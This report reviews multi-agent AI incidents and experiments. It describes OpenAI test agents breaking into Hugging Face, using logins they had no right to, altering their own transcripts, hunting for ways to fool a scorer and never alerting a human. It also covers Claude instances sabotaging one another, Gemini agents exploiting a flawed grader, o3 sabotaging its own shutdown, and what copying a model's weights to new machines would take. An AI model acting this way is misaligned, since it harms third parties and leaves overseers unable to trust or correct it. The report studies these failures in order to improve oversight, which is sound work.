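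The board also outlasted many of the agents that wrote on it. After July 13, a later group of agents found it and adopted the practice of signing messages. On July 19, agents running on yet another internal model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator control. The later agents needed access to what the earlier ones had written, but they did not need the same weights.

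### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, about 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on July 11. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and labelled every motive they found, so one agent could receive several labels.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
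| Shared tools, computing resources or logins | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

When each agent was assigned only one main motive, about 60% were labeled as wanting to understand or reach the scorer and about 30% as wanting solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The motives also overlap, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to see how the scorer had judged them.

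OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood told Fortune the agents already knew how to produce the flag for any task, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the scorer. METR and Redwood's account fits the order of events better, because the agents had the flags by July 9 and attacked on July 11. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter statement published with the technical report, acknowledges that most agents had the correct flag and that the attack did not improve their scores.

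Many agents had only a vague idea of what they might find. JAN183411 reasoned that old records could contain "novel exploration" and that it had a large enough budget to help others.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Only 21 of the 100 agents mentioned helping peers as a reason for joining, but agents on the board usually shared what they found, even when sharing did nothing for their own task. Investigators saw a few explicit trades, but saw no agent that took the group's help while steering everyone else towards its own problem.

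Some agents ran experiments that could end their own run or make their task unwinnable. In one kind of experiment, the result would reach the board only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so the agent could not use it. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. Some recruiters pressured agents to volunteer. One told an agent that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, and that the result would save "hundreds".

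That argument shows why the sacrifices are hard to interpret. Suppose an agent has a probability c of passing its own task, and that giving it up would raise the chance of success for each of n other agents by b. An agent that values every pass equally should volunteer when

nb > c.

With 300 other agents and c at 50%, it should volunteer even if each of them gains only a sixth of a percentage point. An agent that cares only about its own task should never volunteer while c is above zero, but at c = 0 it loses nothing by helping. Many of the volunteers thought they were poisoned and had almost no chance, so their choices are weak evidence of how much they would have given up for the group.

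The most telling cases involve agents that thought they still had something to lose. One had a very large budget left and worried that stopping would forfeit its chance. Others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning that its prospects might be "already near zero". Another promised to run an experiment, tried to delay for two hours, and then appears to have decided to keep its word because others would benefit. But the agent that had first proposed one of these experiments backed out when its own turn came. It put the risk at perhaps more than 20% and the chance of a useful result at less than 5%.

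### Doubts, and silence towards humans

The agents generally understood that they were doing something OpenAI had not asked for. Several wrote that their instructions covered the target program and not Hugging Face. These doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

Pressure from other agents could override an agent's doubts. One agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, although no human had approved the action and the second agent had no more right to approve it than the first.

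Some agents did refuse. One saw that others were breaking into Hugging Face, called it "clearly unethical" and stayed out. Another kept using logins it had no right to use, but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. The oddest case involved two agents that were both using systems agents had broken into. One asked the board whether to email the owner of a restricted dataset to request access. The other vetoed the email on the grounds that it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first obeyed.

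No agent in the transcripts alerted a human. A search found between three and six agents that considered reporting what was going on, but none tried. Some reasoned that it was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some raised the alarm on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority.

Agents also worked together on ways to falsify the record of their actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained altered entries. All the alterations that the investigators found were small tests, aimed at the imagined scorer rather than at people. Agents rarely reasoned about how to deceive humans, although some gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious material they uploaded to Hugging Face. The agents showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought, and the investigators could not determine why.

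### What the group got wrong

By July 13, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. They had built easier versions of many target programs but could not get the test to use them, and they had not found a way to erase what was already in their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some intermediate results that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination served the agents' goals and how much was a distraction.

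Agents got in each other's way. Some ignored holds. One found that another had overwritten its files just before they were due to run. Another complained that a group of processes was blocking its work on Hugging Face's servers and that whoever ran them had ignored its requests to pause. The veto system could also be a formality, as when one agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent.

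Wrong ideas spread as easily as useful ones. Some of the agents' virtual machines occasionally crashed and restarted, and agents hoped to use these resets. They first blamed memory errors, but dropped that theory when others reported resets without a memory shortage. An agent later predicted another wave of resets from the gap between two earlier ones and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the wave did not come when expected. When one agent agreed to try to cause a reset and never reported back, the others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

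In these cases agents eventually corrected the errors on the board, because they could compare a prediction with what happened. But an agent could test the belief about the scorer only by submitting its answer, and by then the agent was about to stop running. The group treated a plausible reading of a public paper as settled, and hundreds of agents with similar ways of thinking built on the mistake without finding it.

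### How far to trust the inquiry

The investigators had unusually good access to evidence, with about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI and the contents of the main message board. In a random sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and identified a likely author for six more. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board.

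They reached that position only on their third visit. They spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. Once they had the larger set, they discovered that agents had altered parts of their own records.

OpenAI chose the period the inquiry would cover, June 26 to July 13, and almost all of the investigators' material came from July 7 onwards. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched questions that METR had published earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.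 They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI removed some details to protect trade secrets and limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

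The most serious weakness is that AI did most of the reading. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them, and checked what they could by hand. Sol made mistakes, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. Instances of Sol had also taken part in the incident. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have caught it if it had lied.

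The counts of messages and agents are more reliable than the reported motives or the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people. The counts come from records and simple searches, while the other findings depend on the judgement of a model with a known tendency to be charitable.

### Broken tasks, training or loyalty

Impossible tasks explain best who came to the board. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about

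(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Agents were also more likely to take part the longer OpenAI let them reason. An agent that can neither solve its task nor stop will try stranger and stranger things, and models that have earned rewards by cheating will look for ways to cheat. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend.

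But a broken task doesn't explain why an agent would take orders from a stranger or run an experiment that could only benefit others. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official messaging tool, and thinks they carried the habit over to places where no such tool was available. It reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also increased, and training sometimes rewarded those attempts.

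This explanation relies on OpenAI's own account, since the outside investigators did not study training. A good test would be to give the same impossible tasks and shared service to a similar model that was never trained for teamwork. Neither report includes such a comparison.

The agents wrote of "peers" and the "collective", and one decided that it should "obey collective". This language suggests loyalty, but a model trained to work in teams would probably write the same things. Helping the group usually also served an agent's own goal of passing its task, and agents of two different models worked on the same board, so nothing indicates a special attachment to copies with the same weights. In the peer-preservation experiments, too, models protected a human colleague about as much as an AI one.

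The simplest explanation is that impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for help, the package service gave them a place to find it, and training for persistence and teamwork kept them going and made them follow one another. Loyalty may have contributed to a few of the sacrifices, but the rest can be explained without it. This explanation is not very reassuring, because people will also give agents impossible tasks in ordinary use, and companies want agents that are persistent and work well in teams.

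### OpenAI's response

OpenAI had evidence of the message board in late May and again on June 27, more than a week before the July tests began. It conceded in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and said in its shorter statement that they "should have". The main failure was poor judgement, since people had seen the signs and did not treat them as a reason to stop.

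The company already used automated monitors to read the chains of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that examining agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face*).

In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It shut down the research model and locked away its weights. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, was still on hold at the end of the month.

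OpenAI describes three main kinds of change:

- **Isolation.** Agents that run risky code get stricter sandboxes, with several independent barriers between them and the internet. Shared services that they can still reach must not offer a way around those barriers.
- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors must read the chains of thought in all training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work.
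- **Training.** OpenAI is rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and teaching them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

The 30-minute rule addresses the failure of June 27 most directly, because doubt is now a reason to stop. The training changes target the causes best supported by the evidence, though OpenAI has not yet published results showing that they work on a large group of agents.

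OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought. But OpenAI had made the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the result does not show how well they would catch new kinds of behaviour. They would also be much less useful against agents that hid their reasoning.

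In another test after the incident, the model was over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during ExploitGym tasks when it ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. If the result holds up, ordinary instructions to stay within bounds make a large difference. As Forlini points out, OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents in July, so outsiders cannot judge how much its wording contributed to the incident.

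Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the incident in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their own models broke into real systems during testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which the company updated through September, describes the July attack as the most severe case of its kind that it has found among its models. OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, but now attributes it to models resorting to misaligned strategies when tasks were hard.

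## What groups of instances do well, and how they fail together

The Hugging Face incident cannot show how much the agents gained or lost by working as a group, because nobody ran the same agents separately. In August 2026, Anthropic reported experiments that allow some such comparisons. Groups of Claude instances searched for software flaws, built games, pooled facts and fought over a server.

### Searching for flaws in software

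Groups do best at work that splits into parts that don't depend on one another. The 45 agents that looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects had this kind of work, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil another's search. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Running Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while independent agents running the same model, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21.

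This comparison favors the group, which used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to look in each project's core code. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core.

| | Group of 45 | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
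| Flaws in core code per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

The group therefore found nearly thirteen times as much in total, three times as much per token, and about one and a half times as much per token in the core code. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on the last measure. That measure somewhat understates the group's efficiency in the core code, because it counts tokens that agents spent searching elsewhere. But independent agents equally free to choose where to look might also have found more.

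Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Anyone checking important software would benefit from using both methods. The choice of model also made a large difference. A group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

### Building one program together

Coordination is harder when agents depend on one another's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. To change the main version of the game, an agent had to open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes into the shared code.

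Anthropic measured how many pull requests the agents merged and how much they worked on files that other agents had also written. The models differed by generation:

| Model | Pull requests merged | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Some, with frequent conflicts |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

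Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests when running Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running Opus 4.6, but closed few of them. Their changes often clashed, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by having each agent stay in its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in this test, merged most of its work while sharing files.

Anthropic tried three ways of organising the agents. One prompt told them to form teams, another listed the teams, and the third made one agent the chief executive. The choice made little difference, which suggests that a model's ability to coordinate depends more on its training than on how the prompt organises the agents. All the games they built were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds unsuited to people. Merging code smoothly shows that agents can avoid interfering with each other's work, but it is little evidence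 of whether they are building anything worthwhile.

### Pooling facts, and spotting a liar

A group should have more information to work with than any one of its members, provided that the members share what they have. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

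A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups of the other models managed only 17 to 36%, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Like human groups, the agents either kept their own facts to themselves or dropped them too easily once the others seemed to agree.

Another experiment shows the danger of agents trusting one another more. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four others. One of the four lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have found the liar by comparing them, though it wasn't told that a source might be unreliable. Mythos 5's accuracy stayed close to 85% however often the liar lied, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

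Making agents more trusting would help them with the hidden facts but also make them easier for the liar to fool. Human institutions handle this by treating sources differently. A court, for example, gives less weight to a witness who stands to gain from the verdict, but may still accept the word of a lone witness. Anthropic points out that agents have no equivalent, and usually no reputation to lose.

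### When every instance makes the same choice

In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently picked the branch name "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs also gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group to build impressive things, more than half of the agents chose one of two classic programming projects. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

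When instances all make the same choice, the result can be harmless, as with a repeated story title, but it can also use up a shared resource. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Asking more often helps an agent if the others ask rarely, but when every agent does it, none of them gains and the queue is flooded.

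Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing such a system. That would work only if the agents were inclined to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate still settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

Economists and computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) recounts Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's proof that such a monoculture can leave people worse off even if the shared algorithm is better than any alternative.

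Ballestero and colleagues give an example with two firms hiring from a pool in which half the applicants are highly productive. Each firm uses an AI agent to screen either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If the agents read different kinds of document, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive. If both read the same kind, the share is 69%. Each agent is equally accurate in both cases, but when they read the same kind, a good applicant misjudged by one firm is also misjudged by the other, so the second firm no longer corrects the first firm's mistakes.

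The loss can grow when agents keep acting on the same system. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* studies AI traders. Their shared mistakes change the market they all respond to in the next round, so errors in one round can contribute to errors in the next.

This kind of similarity can be hard to tell from collusion. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game still matched prices without a private channel. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but matching prices alone would not prove it. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under fierce competition, because each would undercut the others until the price was close to cost. A price that stayed well above cost would be evidence of collusion, but Anthropic doesn't report the prices for this version of the game. Removing the public price board as well would show whether the sellers needed to see one another's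 prices to match them.

### Instances with conflicting orders

Instances that share weights can still work against each other. After seeing a similar conflict in real use, Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The program ran on one server that all three could control. At first, none had any information about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

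Instances of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They shut each other out of accounts, stopped each other's programs and disguised their own. They often took a long time to consider the obvious explanation, that someone had given another agent a different order, or never considered it.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the fight continued until time ran out. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

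The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In several runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before later restoring their access and making peace. Anthropic therefore warns that greater capability does not make a model more cooperative and can let it use force sooner.

A truce may not give the users what they asked for either. In many of the successful runs, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest to see which language made the program perform best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but it expected to win. It won, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. This comes close to collusion in the narrow sense, because the agents replaced their users' orders with an agreement that no user had approved.

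### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

Groups can also agree on something that no member had a reason to prefer. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, using ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. *Science Advances* published the final version in 2026.

In one experiment, half the agents in a group start with one meaningless label and half with another. At each step, the experimenters pick an agent at random, show it which labels all the others currently support, and ask it to choose one. The agents have no memory of earlier steps, and nobody tells them to agree. Groups of 50 GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agents became unanimous in all 20 runs, after an average of at most ten choices per agent, while groups of 50 GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku agents never became unanimous.

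A single formula describes nearly all the models. Let m be the share of agents that support label A minus the share that support B. The next agent chooses A with probability

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the "majority force", which measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula for the atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with their neighbours.

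Suppose 60% of the agents support A, so m = 0.2. If β is 3.75, the next agent chooses A with 82% probability, and the majority grows. If β is 0.5, the probability is 55%, below A's current share, and the majority shrinks. A small majority tends to grow only when β is above 1.

Unanimity needs a stronger pull. Once all the agents support A, each one still switches to B with a probability of about e^(−2β) when its turn comes. A group of N agents will therefore have less than one dissenter on average only if

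β > ½ ln N.

For 1,000 agents, β must be above about 3.5. The majority force of most models weakens as the group grows, which gives each of these models a maximum group size. De Marzo and colleagues estimate the maximum at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the limit comes from perception. In its tests, models recognised a large majority in groups of every size, but had more trouble noticing a slight one as the list of agents grew. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major drop in performance when models counted items in longer lists, so poor counting is probably not the whole explanation.

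The evidence at 1,000 agents is thin. The preprint's figure for how long GPT-4 Turbo took to agree at that size comes from a single run. All the models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may have no limit that matters in practice. The University of Konstanz's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares the result with Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 to 200 people with whom a person can keep up a relationship. The comparison is weak because keeping up a friendship is very different from choosing a label on a list, and the researchers did not give people the label task.

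De Marzo calls majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself" in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. The agents did not divide any work or consider what the others wanted.

### How a group can differ from its members

Following the majority is useful when any choice will do, but it can spread mistakes. Dolan describes two follow-up studies by De Marzo's group. In one, models answered simple visual questions perfectly when alone, but began to give wrong answers after reading that other participants had chosen them. They conformed more when the others were "scientists" or "judges" than when they were "kids" or "chatbots". In the other, a few agents programmed to insist on a harmful opinion could win over a group of 50. The group kept the opinion after the researchers removed those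 agents.

A group can also drift in a direction that testing a single instance would not predict. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used a naming game like the one City St George's describes, but with only two words and a memory of five meetings. When the words were "her" and "his", four models began with nearly identical preferences, yet populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" while those of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". In another case, a single Llama agent preferred one word, but groups of six or more settled on the other.

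Larger populations were more predictable. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. To study populations that large, Flint and colleagues measured the probability of each response a model could give to every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate the agents. Running the models directly gave closely matching results.

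The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that a group may lack the safety properties of its members, such as accepting correction, and may have dangerous abilities that no member has. A developer who wants to know how 10,000 agents will behave therefore has to test groups as well as individuals. Results from small groups can also be misleading, since Llama's preference reversed only at six agents.

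### The mathematics agents that cheated and protested

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents both spread misconduct and resisted it. According to Clark, in *Import AI 472*, the company set 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to work on 71 mathematics problems, from simple exercises to open conjectures. The prompt forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected. The agents could post on a public message board, send private messages, and see every successful submission in a shared library.

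The agents solved 37 problems correctly in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them, called prover-theta, found a flaw that let false proofs pass the automatic grader. Its submissions went into the library, where other agents could copy the trick. Within 27 minutes, the grader had marked all 34 remaining problems as solved.

DeepMind divided the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
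|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Did not notice the flaw before the problems ran out |

The agents that switched to cheating had reasons familiar from human workplaces. They saw false proofs pass and decided that the warning was a bluff. Solved problems also disappeared from the list, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and then lose the problem to a cheat.

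The whistleblowers tried several ways to stop the cheating. One filed bug reports and said it would do no more proofs until the organisers restored fair rules. Another posted on the public board that the exercise was "a sham". Others, including some that had cheated, proposed repairs to the grader. None of this worked, because nobody was reading the reports as they came in and the agents could not remove false proofs.

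This is evidence that copies don't always act as a bloc. All 100 agents had the same weights and the same rule, but 14 cheated and 24 protested. Differences in what they had seen, and perhaps chance, were enough to divide them. It is less encouraging that the 14 could use up all the remaining problems in under half an hour. A cheat that others can copy spreads immediately, before objections have had time to take effect.

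DeepMind recommends giving agents open communication tools that people can audit, along with ways to dispute claims and penalise offenders. The public board made the cheating visible, but a human or another system would have needed to act on it within minutes.

### Why many copies are not many witnesses

With 1,200 agents on the message board during the Hugging Face incident, it may seem surprising that none alerted a human. Suppose that each agent had only a 0.5% chance of reporting wrongdoing. If they decided independently, the probability that at least one would do so is

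1 − (1 − 0.005)^1200 = 99.8%.

If all 1,200 agents make the same decision, the probability of at least one report is still 0.5%, the same as for a single agent. Between these extremes, if the agents fall into g clusters and all the agents in a cluster make the same decision, the probability is 1 − 0.995^g.

| Clusters that decide independently | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
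| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,200 | 99.8% |

It would take 139 clusters to make a report more likely than not.

Which row applies depends on what the 0.5% means. It could be the chance that randomness in how an instance picks its tokens leads it to reasoning that ends in a report. Each copy picks its own tokens, so 1,200 copies would almost certainly produce at least one report. But the 0.5% could also be an outsider's estimate of the chance that training has given the model any tendency to report in such cases. Then the answer is the same for every copy, and running more copies does not change it.

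The incident looks more like a shared reluctance to report than bad luck, because the few agents that Wijk and colleagues found considering a report all dropped the idea. The agents had also read the same messages, many of which treated the attack as normal. DeepMind's mathematics agents had an explicit rule against cheating and a place to send complaints, and many complained. This suggests the situation matters as well as the model, although the two experiments differed too much to isolate the cause.

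Even different models are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example whether one follows from the other. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. However many judges one adds at that correlation, the total cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Even a correlation of 0.05 would make 1,200 judges worth only about 20.

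The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, the panel was right only 90.9% of the time, so unanimity is weaker evidence than it appears. Some of this could come from ambiguous sentences that mislead everyone, but Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only 7 to 14% of the gap. Human annotators also make correlated errors, but less so, scoring 5.8 on the same measure.

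Instances of one model would presumably be more alike than Kohli's nine judges. Using more capable models may not solve the problem either. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel et al., 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the more accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers.

Raising an alarm is easier than winning a vote because it takes only one dissenter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting did not reliably identify the correct answer. Someone who receives a report of wrongdoing from one agent among 1,200 has the same difficulty telling whether it is correct, unless it contains evidence they can check.

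An operator who wants agents to act as witnesses should therefore make them differ in ways that affect their judgement. A few monitors running other models, with instructions to look for misconduct and no stake in the task, could be more useful than hundreds of extra copies. Ballestero and colleagues found that giving agents different personas or making their answers more random also reduced agreement. Randomness alone is a poor remedy, because it varies the answers without making any of them better informed.

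Questioning agents before they confer would also help. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that interaction itself can make agents more alike, and the remedies it tested did not prevent this. An agent that reports privately, before reading its peers' decisions, at least cannot have followed them yet.

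## Copying and spreading across networks

In most of the groups described so far, people decided how many agents to start. An AI system could spread beyond that number in three ways, which discussions of "self-replication" often fail to distinguish. It could copy its weights to new machines and run there. It could open more sessions of a model that a company hosts. Or text from one agent could change what other agents do and lead them to pass the text on, much as a computer worm spreads between machines.

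| | Copying weights | Opening hosted sessions | Spreading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it needs** | The weights, and machines with enough memory to run them | An account or login, and somebody's money | Agents that read one another's text and act on it |
| **What stops it** | Guarded weights, secure machines, detection of large transfers | Spending limits and monitoring | Agents that don't take orders from such text |
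| **Who can end it** | The owners of the machines, one by one | The provider, all at once | Operators of the agents, and hosts of the pages they share |

Copying the weights doesn't by itself move an agent, because much of what the agent is trying to do is in its context. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a system as self-replicating only if it sets up a complete working replica, with its weights, application code and the software that runs them.

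*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, doubts that an agent would always escape by sending its weights out of a laboratory. If the agent's goal is about itself, it gains nothing from a copy's success elsewhere. But some models may care about their copies. In tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt asked it to let "the machine" be shut down rather than "yourself". *How to Count AIs* treats such results as a sign that models care about their copies, though a change of wording is weak evidence for that.

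### The burden of moving a large model

A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending them over a connection of 1 gigabit a second takes about 2.2 hours. To run at a useful speed, the model must fit into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Seven accelerators with 141 gigabytes each hold only 987 gigabytes, so the copy needs at least eight. That leaves 128 gigabytes for the caches of all its conversations.

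The same arithmetic gives very different results for other model sizes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, mentions estimates that some frontier models are larger than the largest size in the table.

| Number of weights | Size at one byte each | Transfer at 1 gigabit a second | Accelerators with 141 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 5 TB | 11 hours | 36 |
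| 1 trillion | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 8 |
| 122 billion | 122 GB | 16 minutes | 1 |
| 27 billion | 27 GB | 4 minutes | 1 |

Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the file sizes and transfer times, and a trillion weights would fit on four accelerators. Hardware would still be a bigger obstacle than the transfer. A thief can wait a few hours for a file, but few machines have eight such chips, and their owners would probably notice if somebody else started using them.

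Nobody needs to steal the weights of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model that can already carry out sophisticated hacking on its own. Smaller open-weight models fit on a single chip, and some fit on consumer graphics cards.

### Tests of the whole sequence

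Early tests measured the skills needed for self-replication one at a time. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, setting up a copy on new machines and keeping it running there. In 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The researchers concluded that the five models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

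Completing several tasks in a row is harder than passing each one separately. Clark reports that a later self-replicating agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them 53% of the time, and then copied itself 88% of the time, using ready-made tools for the last stage. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%.

Palisade Research tested the full sequence in May 2026 (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The researchers told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The last column excludes runs in which the agent refused.

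| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
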